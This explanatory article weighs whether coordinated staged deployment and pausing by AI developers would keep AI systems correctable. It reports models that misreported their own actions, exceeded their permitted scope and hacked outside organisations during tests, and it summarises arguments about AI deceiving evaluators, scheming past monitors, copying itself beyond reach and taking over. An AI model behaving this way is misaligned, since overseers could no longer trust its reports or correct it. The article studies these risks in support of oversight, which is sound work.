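# Would coordinated, staged deployment by AI developers keep AI systems correctable?

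## What is coordinated staged deployment, and what is it meant to protect?

Under coordinated staged deployment, competing developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would all follow the same steps for putting each new system into use, with a safety check before each step. The purpose is to keep AI systems correctable, which means that people can notice when a system behaves badly and successfully retrain it, restrict it or shut it down. Advocates most want to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain enough power, against human wishes, that people can no longer correct them.

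OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into this problem in September 2026. It had planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model needed less help with complex jobs than the version already on sale and gave up less often, but OpenAI's own researchers found that it had become worse in two ways. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model at times gave false accounts of what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

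Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thinks the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company that spends a few months on repairs may therefore find its customers already using a rival's equivalent. OpenAI spent seven weeks on repairs before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It advertised that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the release date alone whether OpenAI had found the cause of the fault or only reduced the symptom.

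### How the systems come to misbehave

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek some months behind.

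In part of the training, the developer sets a task, scores the result and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A result reached by a trick may score as well as one reached in the way the developer intended. Some researchers think this could produce misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. They think such systems would gather resources and resist change, because access and continued operation help with almost any goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. Amodei has objected that pessimists make a "hidden assumption" that AI systems would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter under the LessWrong post *on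 the adolescence of technology* replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion.

### The five steps of correction

However that dispute is settled, correcting an AI system has five requirements. Someone must notice that the system is behaving badly. Someone must find out which model was responsible and what in its training or set-up caused the behaviour. The people in charge must decide to act, they must still have the power to act, and their fix must work. If any one of these requirements isn't met, the system stays uncorrected.

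Harmful actions by AI systems can be hard to notice and to attribute. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before it could say that its model Claude had hacked three outside organisations. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce found tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence.

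Developers also have to look for the causes of failures in training. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei attributed Anthropic's own incidents partly to poor filtering of broken training environments. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra, and it hopes to build later models on the same base. If the cause is in that base and the company doesn't investigate, its next product will have the same fault.

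Competition affects both steps mainly by leaving developers less time and fewer people for them. When Anthropic decided in the autumn to put more effort into safeguards, it reassigned dozens of technical employees, most of them from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports. Until they moved, these employees did the work that keeps a company competitive.

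Competition puts the most pressure on the decision to act, because a company can find a fault without losing customers but may lose many by withholding the product. In GPT-6.1 Astra, the fault was also closely related to the selling point. Buyers pay for persistence, and the model's greater persistence made it better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* cites Jain on how hard it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

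A developer that is willing to correct its system may be unable to by the time it acts, because copies are running on machines it does not control or because its customers depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the Hugging Face agents did minimal economic damage. Competition makes developers more likely to lose control in these ways, because it rewards companies that give agents more users and wider permissions sooner. Whether a sufficiently capable system could escape correction even without competition is a separate question, which depends on the arguments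 about AI takeover.

The fix then has to work, and OpenAI's experience that month suggests it may not. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model's release, describes a new test, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Before the end of the month, researchers had found GPT-6 Astra's successor exceeding its scope. Either the improvement did not carry over to the successor, or the test had missed something. More time helps with a problem like that only if researchers can use it to learn how to make a fix that lasts.

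### Inside the company, outside it, and beyond recall

External deployment makes a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, including for research on the next one. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned external deployment. Jain said that the company wants its development to be safe in both settings, but added that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Her wording suggests a lower bar for use inside the company.

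Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but says companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Customers would see slower progress while the models inside each company kept improving, partly by working on their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or "full" recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. A check that applies only when a model is released to the public would come after much of this work.

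For the same reason, Anthropic has begun an experiment in limiting its internal use of new models. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research once it has satisfied itself that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

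Whether a developer can take back a release depends on how people get access to the model. Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic use models through servers run by the company or its partners, so the company can withdraw a model, restrict it or replace it with a retrained version, though it cannot undo harm already done. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, and the developer cannot withdraw or change those copies. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, and Anthropic said it moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January partly to protect better against theft.

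Internal deployment falls somewhere between the two. A company can switch a model off in an afternoon, but the code the model wrote and any successor it helped train remain. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an aggregator's account of Amodei's November essay.

### The instruments

A staged rollout expands a model's user base, permissions or capabilities in steps, with a check before each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and programmers who build on its models. This was a staged rollout in form, but how many problems such a rollout can catch depends on what the company looks for between steps and whether a few days are long enough to find it.

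In a shared pause, several developers stop specified work under the same conditions. OpenAI acted alone when it stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026, and it decided for itself that it would resume only once it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It has since resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

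Pacing is a milder relative of the pause. It slows the growth of capabilities, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei specifies that companies would go on training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a notation that fits the idea. Let C_AI(t) stand for what AI systems can do at time t that has real consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap between the two is

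G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second. Pacing tries to slow the first while people work on the second. Nobody has a unit in which to measure either term, and a widening gap does not by itself prove that control has failed, as both authors stress. Critics of pacing doubt that a slower approach helps when nobody knows where the danger begins. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to easing off the accelerator while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sane course is to stop the car.

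Information sharing means that developers tell one another, or a public body, about incidents, dangerous behaviour, test results and safety methods. According to KTVU, Google reported on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. If Google had noticed the intrusions and warned its rivals in May, OpenAI could have checked its own test arrangements before its agents reached Hugging Face in July.

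A legal gate is a rule that forbids training, using or releasing a model until it meets a public authority's conditions. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 contains several. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before a much more capable model could help improve the next generation.

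### One developer or all of them

Any developer can stage its releases, pause its training or publish its mishaps alone, but this protects people only from that developer's models, not from a rival's models with the same fault. While OpenAI was reworking Astra, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Nothing suggests that those models share Astra's fault, but OpenAI's restraint could not have kept them off the market if they did.

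How much a developer gives up by holding back also depends on how many others do the same. If every developer waits six weeks, their order stays roughly the same, but a developer that waits alone loses six weeks in a field where a few months separate the leaders. It also knows that someone else may release the risky capability on schedule anyway. This problem affects each instrument differently. A company that alone reports its failures gives rivals useful warnings and gives critics material to use against it, and it gets no reports in return. A legal gate binds every company within a country, so the party left outside is likely to be another country. A developer or country that stays outside an agreement is usually called a holdout, and a single capable holdout can weaken the case for everyone else to keep waiting.

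In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Competing executives have some interest in blaming the competition, so the statement is better evidence that they want a coordinated option than that none of them could slow down alone.

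Anthropic's conduct since then is mixed evidence on whether a single developer can restrain itself. In September, the only step it took unconditionally was to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Infobae observed that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. By the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models, and spoken of "costly delays". A single developer can evidently exercise some restraint, but six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose the length itself.

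Amodei believes that one company's restraint also spreads to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and he says those companies then take far more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the effect is real but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to produce it, which drives its rivals to build faster as well as more carefully. Amodei partly agrees, conceding that Anthropic's example has the most influence when the company leads and that its lead accelerates the whole field.

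## Do arguments for AI takeover assume that developers race?

Published arguments for AI takeover differ on whether it depends on developers racing. In some, competition makes takeover more likely, but it could happen without any. Others describe failures that only competition produces. A few writers think that any developer who builds a powerful enough system with present methods will lose control of it, whether or not the developer has rivals. Coordination would remove most of the danger if takeover could happen only because of racing, but it would do much less if a single careful developer with no rivals could also lose control, unless developers agreed not to build the system at all.

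### A company that does not stop

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) states the racing assumption most openly. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, argues that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three simplifying assumptions hold. One, "racing forward", is that companies "aggressively attempt to train the most powerful and world-changing models" they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity combined. Another is that a familiar training method keeps working as models grow, until they can do frontier science on their own. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies work hard on everyday good behaviour but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

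Cotra's story has one company, Magma, and one model, Alex. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of tasks scored by human evaluators, and sometimes Alex can score higher by misleading them than by being honest. Cotra expects a model that understands its own training to exploit these cases. It would behave well wherever people might catch it misbehaving, pass every safety test, and deceive people when that would raise its score. She calls this "playing the training game."

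Magma then puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies work faster than people can follow, so the staff judge them by crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Eventually the copies could get more reward by seizing control of whatever determines the reward than by continuing to please their operators. If Magma catches and penalises an early attempt, the penalty favours models that wait until an attempt would succeed.

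Rival developers play no part in the events of this story. Read literally, the racing-forward assumption requires only that the company doesn't stop, so a monopolist could satisfy it, and so could a group of developers who had agreed on every step and still went on to train Alex. Cotra mentions rivals to explain why she thinks the assumption may turn out to be true. She has the impression that many safety researchers hope companies will push on until they reach a dangerous level of capability and then pause. She is less optimistic, because she expects that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to build such systems, and that everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. A footnote makes the same point about correction. Magma could respond to a warning sign by shutting Alex down for good, but unless Magma was very far ahead, somebody else would probably deploy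 a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one.

Cotra adopts the assumption as a starting point, says she isn't claiming it is true, and leaves the question of what happens if companies do stop to later posts by her colleague Holden Karnofsky. She claims that avoiding takeover probably takes more than the basic measures, not that it is extremely hard. Quoting her "more likely than not" as a forecast therefore leaves out its conditions.

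Coordination could change two of those conditions. If developers agreed to stop at some level of capability, the racing-forward assumption would be false. They would probably also do more than the naive minimum on safety, since Cotra thinks the two assumptions go together, because when the least cautious companies race ahead, basic precautions may be all that anyone takes. But coordination doesn't by itself change the training method. If developers paused and then resumed with the same method, they would be back in the scenario she describes.

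### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into premises so that readers could dispute them one by one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also model the world well enough to represent what gaining or losing power over people would lead to. He states six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

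| Premise | Probability | Where competition comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | He does not rely on it. |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | A little: rivalry pushes organisations to automate more of their long-term work. |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not. | 40% | Rivalry is one reason why people might deploy a system they have doubts about. |
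| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | Less responsible developers go first, and others follow so as not to fall behind. |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Safeguards cost careful developers ground against careless ones. |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. | 95% | None. |

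The six numbers multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not break the new figure down by premise there.

In his chapter on deployment, Carlsmith asks why anyone would release a system that is going to seek power against their wishes. One answer is that they don't know it will. Another is that they benefit from the release even if it goes wrong later. Carlsmith lists seven things that could push a decision-maker towards deployment: profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, the momentum of scientific progress, keeping up with a competitor, and preventing someone else from deploying first. Only the last two require a rival. A developer with no competitors would still want the profit, and other people would still suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Economists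 call such harm an externality. Carlsmith compares it to the harm from carbon emissions, and a company can emit too much carbon even if it has no competitors.

He illustrates this temptation with an imagined species of chimpanzee engineered to be cleverer than humans and willing to design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, people would find it very hard to leave the chimpanzees in the laboratory, even if they knew the animals might seize power given the chance. Patients would want the vaccine even if no one were competing. Rivalry adds to the temptation, because politicians and companies that refused to use the chimpanzees would lose to those that did.

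Carlsmith treats the racing argument with some caution. He describes a feedback loop in which one developer accepts more risk to stay ahead, its rivals respond by accepting more, and each must then go further or drop out. Formal race models describe when this happens. He also notes that drug companies compete hard to be first to market without a collapse in safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces limit how careless they can be. The number of developers matters separately, because even if none were racing, a larger number would make it likelier that at least one was overconfident or indifferent. An agreement that slowed all developers down but left each to judge its own systems would not solve that problem.

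In the chapter on correction, Carlsmith asks whether people would stop a system that had already begun to misbehave. A laboratory that notices its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily switch it off, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to stop. He expects early failures in weak systems and thinks people may well learn from these "warning shots". Societies have turned away from technologies before, as with human cloning. He also draws a pessimistic comparison to climate change, where emissions kept rising after scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

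Competition affects correction mainly through the alignment tax, the extra expense or lost capability that comes with a safer method. A developer that accepts this tax alone ends up with weaker systems than a careless rival, and it may need strong systems to defend against the rival's. Coordination would help directly, because every developer would bear the tax. The chapter also describes failures that have little to do with rivals. Developers may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause, for example when a system penalised for lying learns to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Capabilities may grow too fast for institutions to respond. And a system may behave well long after deployment because misbehaving isn't yet worth the risk.

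### What coordination would do to the 5%

If Carlsmith's argument is roughly right, his numbers show how much coordination could matter. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are the ones whose probabilities coordination could plausibly lower. A long enough pause might also lower the probability of premise 1, since his deadline is 2070, but that would mostly delay the danger.

If coordinated checks before each release halved the probability of premise 4, from 65% to 32.5%, the product would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. If developers also became much better at withdrawing faulty systems together, so that premise 5 fell from 40% to 20%, the product would be 1.3%. If the total risk is instead above 10%, as Carlsmith came to believe, the first change would leave it above 5%, close to his original estimate, and both changes together would leave it above 2.5%.

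The halvings are illustrative, since nobody has measured how a staged rollout would change either probability. Carlsmith's uncertainty is also larger than the effect of the halvings. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

A less obvious problem is that the premises may be correlated. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so changing one can change the next. Suppose coordination halves the probability of premise 4, but only by removing failures that people would have contained anyway. Most of the remaining failures would then be ones that spread, so the probability of premise 5 would rise from 40% to 80%. The product would return to 5.1%, and coordination would have prevented a great deal of damage without making takeover less likely. Correlation could also help. Developers who had practised stopping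 together over small faults would probably do so faster over a large one, so a single agreement would lower both probabilities.

The estimated effect of coordination also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. In an appendix, Carlsmith condenses it into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to a little under 5%. Coordination would affect the last two, and halving their probabilities gives 1.1%. In the longer version it would affect three premises, and halving those probabilities gives 0.6%. Coordination looks almost twice as effective in the second calculation only because the argument is divided differently. The calculation is useful for identifying which premises coordination would affect, but much less useful for estimating the size of the effect.

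### Failures that need competition

In Carlsmith's and Cotra's accounts, something is wrong with the AI systems themselves. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has described failures in which each system may do roughly what its owner asks. In his essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), companies hand more and more of their management to AI. The most automated companies outcompete those that keep people in charge, and increasingly trade with one another in ways people can no longer follow. By the time people realise the automated economy is using up things they need to survive, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. It makes little difference which company or system takes each step, because if one held back, another would take its place.

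In Critch's story, the takeover happens only because ordinary businesses that use AI compete with each other. These businesses far outnumber frontier developers. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other developers agreed to check every model before release, they might find nothing wrong with any of the models in the story, since the harm comes from how thousands of companies use them together. An agreement among developers would help only if it also limited what customers could hand over to the systems, for instance by keeping a person in charge of certain decisions.

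Carlsmith similarly writes that misbehaviour by many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that no single system or release had caused. He doesn't think that one AI has to end up ruling the world, and points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules them. Sienicki and Sienicki go further, treating competitive deployment, autonomous misalignment, organisational failure and harmful human use as distinct pathways that may interact but need not share causes or safeguards. On their account, anyone who claims that coordination reduces the overall risk has to consider the pathways it leaves open as well as the one it blocks.

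### Failures that need no competition

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence, AI that is better than humans at almost every kind of mental work, would kill everyone. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, so they can't choose a system's goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's goals would probably leave no room for people. They also argue that developers could test their control methods only on weaker systems beforehand, and would not get a second attempt if those methods failed on a superintelligence.

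None of these steps involves a rival developer. By this argument, a careful international consortium using present methods would fail for the same reasons as a reckless start-up, only later. A staged rollout would therefore give little protection, since the system would pass each stage until it was strong enough to ignore the next check. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares are among the strongest supporters of coordination. They want an international agreement that nobody will build superintelligence. Competition matters to them because it makes such an agreement hard to reach, not because it affects whether the builder survives.

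In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky bases his argument on methods too, but he leaves more room for a careful developer to avoid disaster. He argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely without specific countermeasures, even when the builders mean well. Much therefore depends on whether effective countermeasures exist and whether developers take the time to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone now knows of any good enough for a superintelligence.

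Much of the disagreement is about how long the dangerous period lasts. If AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, what researchers learn from the weaker systems may be out of date before they can apply it. If the systems stay near human level for years, researchers can study misbehaviour that is serious but still correctable. A commenter under *The Problem*, a LessWrong post about the institute's case, judges that a three-year window would make takeover about three times less likely. That is one reader's guess, but developers might be able to create such a window by agreeing to work for several years with systems near human level. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would help only if someone used the time to find methods very different from today's.

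### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a well-known scenario that lets readers compare racing with slowing down from the same starting point. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing AI research at about 50 times human thinking speed. DeepCent is two months behind. The Chinese government fears losing and is interested in an arms control treaty, but American officials prefer to extend their lead.

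In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned for mainly technical reasons. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable claims, could not distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. *AI 2027* also briefly mentions a second reason, that decision-makers were not willing enough to give up performance for safety. The race with China contributes to this second reason but doesn't explain the technical problem.

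OpenBrain's researchers then find worrying but inconclusive evidence about Agent-4. Detectors that look inside the model for signs of deceptive reasoning keep going off, but they are prone to false alarms. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that the company's methods would neither remove scheming nor reliably reveal it, but this doesn't prove that Agent-4 is scheming. Colleagues reply that even if it were scheming, an older model is monitoring it inside secure data centres.

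The story then splits on whether an oversight committee keeps using Agent-4 or slows down to investigate. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own goals, and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarises it. Outside researchers join the work, and the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, in an introduction to the team's later work, call this an irreversible concentration of power.

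The two endings have the same faulty model and the same rival at the same distance until they split. So in this scenario, competition contributes relatively little to the fault but strongly affects whether anyone acts on it. That fits Carlsmith's argument better than Yudkowsky and Soares's. In their view, the investigation would achieve far less than the slowdown ending depicts.

The second ending is weak evidence that slowing down works, though, because its outcome was chosen in advance. The race ending was written first, without aiming at any particular outcome, and the second was then added to show a more hopeful one. A note in *AI 2027* says the hopeful ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. The scenario can therefore show what a successful slowdown might involve, but not how likely a slowdown is to succeed.

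In *AI 2027*, the slowdown is possible because the American government gives OpenBrain time by concentrating the country's computing power in one project, not because rivals agree to slow down. A company without that help would have less time. The race may also be closer than the original story assumed. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, saw several companies competing for the lead, so it wrote a variant in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each one month behind. In that variant, OpenBrain would lose its lead if it alone carried out an investigation that took longer than a month.

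The team has since moved towards recommending coordination. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified deal against runaway self-improvement, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### When nobody can see the fault

A serious remaining objection to coordination is that every frontier developer could join an agreement, wait as long as it requires, run every test, find nothing wrong, and then deploy a misaligned system together. Carlsmith's argument allows for this, because a system that seeks deployment has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. In Cotra's story, the safety tests also find nothing wrong. Agreement might even make the result worse. If all the developers rely on the same tests, they will miss the same problems, and passing those tests may persuade governments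 and customers to trust the system with more.

Supporters of coordination can reply that it gives developers the chance to look for faults. A developer in a close race may skip the investigation that would reveal a fault, or find the fault and release the system anyway. The *AI 2027* team also wants the agreement to improve these investigations. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups could check their work. The essay contrasts this with companies "racing each other in secrecy". This transparency would let more people look for faults, including some with no stake in whether the system passes.

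How far this answers the objection depends on two probabilities. Let p be the chance that a system is misaligned, d the chance that an investigation reveals the fault if there is one, and a the chance that developers then act and their fix works. The chance that a misaligned system goes into use uncorrected is

p(1 − d·a).

Competition mostly lowers a, and coordination could raise it. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 40% and coordination raises a from 30% to 90%. If an investigation has a 50% chance of finding the fault (d), the risk falls from 34% to 22%. If d is only 10%, the risk falls from 38.8% to 36.4%. The agreement reduces the risk five times as much in the first case, even if developers keep it equally well in both.

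Coordination can also raise d by giving researchers time to build better instruments, but time alone may not be enough. Cotra warns that the two sides could look at the same evidence for years and draw opposite conclusions, because a model that has become safe and a model that has learnt to anticipate the tests would both stop failing them. She wants researchers to work out in advance which tests should reassure people even if the model may be trying to pass them, and what observation should lead companies to slow down or halt. A pause in which nobody answers these questions would barely change d.

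Amodei's case for pacing depends on the same probability. He thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on its developers' choices, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. The blogger Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find out in time if safe development becomes impossible. A developer that couldn't tell would continue building, believing it was keeping the promise.

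## Why would developers who fear the same disaster still race?

A disaster that would ruin every developer gives each of them a reason to be careful. In models of AI races built by economists and AI researchers, that reason is often too weak to stop the race, because a developer that hurries keeps everything it gains by being early but bears only part of the extra risk.

### The incentive in a small example

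Suppose two companies compete for a market that is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the other. If both are careful, or if both hurry, each has a 50% chance of leading. A company that hurries while its rival is careful has an 80% chance. Each company that hurries also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both. The numbers are invented, but they give these expected earnings for one of the companies:

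| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 19 |
| Company hurries | 76 | 45 |

Each company expects a better result from hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and each expects 45, although each could have expected 50 if both had been careful. These figures already include the possible disaster, so neither company has overlooked it.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reviews research on such dilemmas and reports that they persist even when everyone fully understands the collective harm, unless something enforces cooperation. Players who meet repeatedly are a partial exception, because they can keep each other cooperating by threatening to retaliate if they are patient and can see what the other has done.

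A shared danger can stop a race, but only if it is large compared with what a company gains by getting ahead. If each hurrying company added 40 points to the chance of disaster instead of 5, a company facing a careful rival would earn 50 by being careful and 48 by hurrying. Facing a hurrying rival, it would earn 12 by being careful and 10 by hurrying. Both companies would then be careful without any agreement.

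### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

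Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. For a commercial developer, e could represent the share of the value it loses when a competitor succeeds first.

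In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, so all n teams choose the same s. Suppose one of them trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth s·e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has now made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop trimming when the gain and the loss are equal:

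s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e·n).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e·n). If μ is at least e·n, every team takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

When μ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from least to most capable. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. At an enmity of 0.5, it is zero with two teams and 60% with five. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Greater enmity raises the risk because overtaking a rival is worth more.

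Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the report's formula gives a disaster risk of about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. When μ is low, cutting precautions does more to help a team win, and extra teams raise the risk in this version of the model as well.

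Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge, and mention agreements under which teams would take more care than they would choose on their own. Their model can't show whether teams would keep such an agreement, because each team chooses its precautions once and then the race ends. In a real race, developers can watch one another and respond.

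### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia University, wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, firms can respond to each other continuously.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

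There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, written λ, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further past the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits of

exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

Each firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

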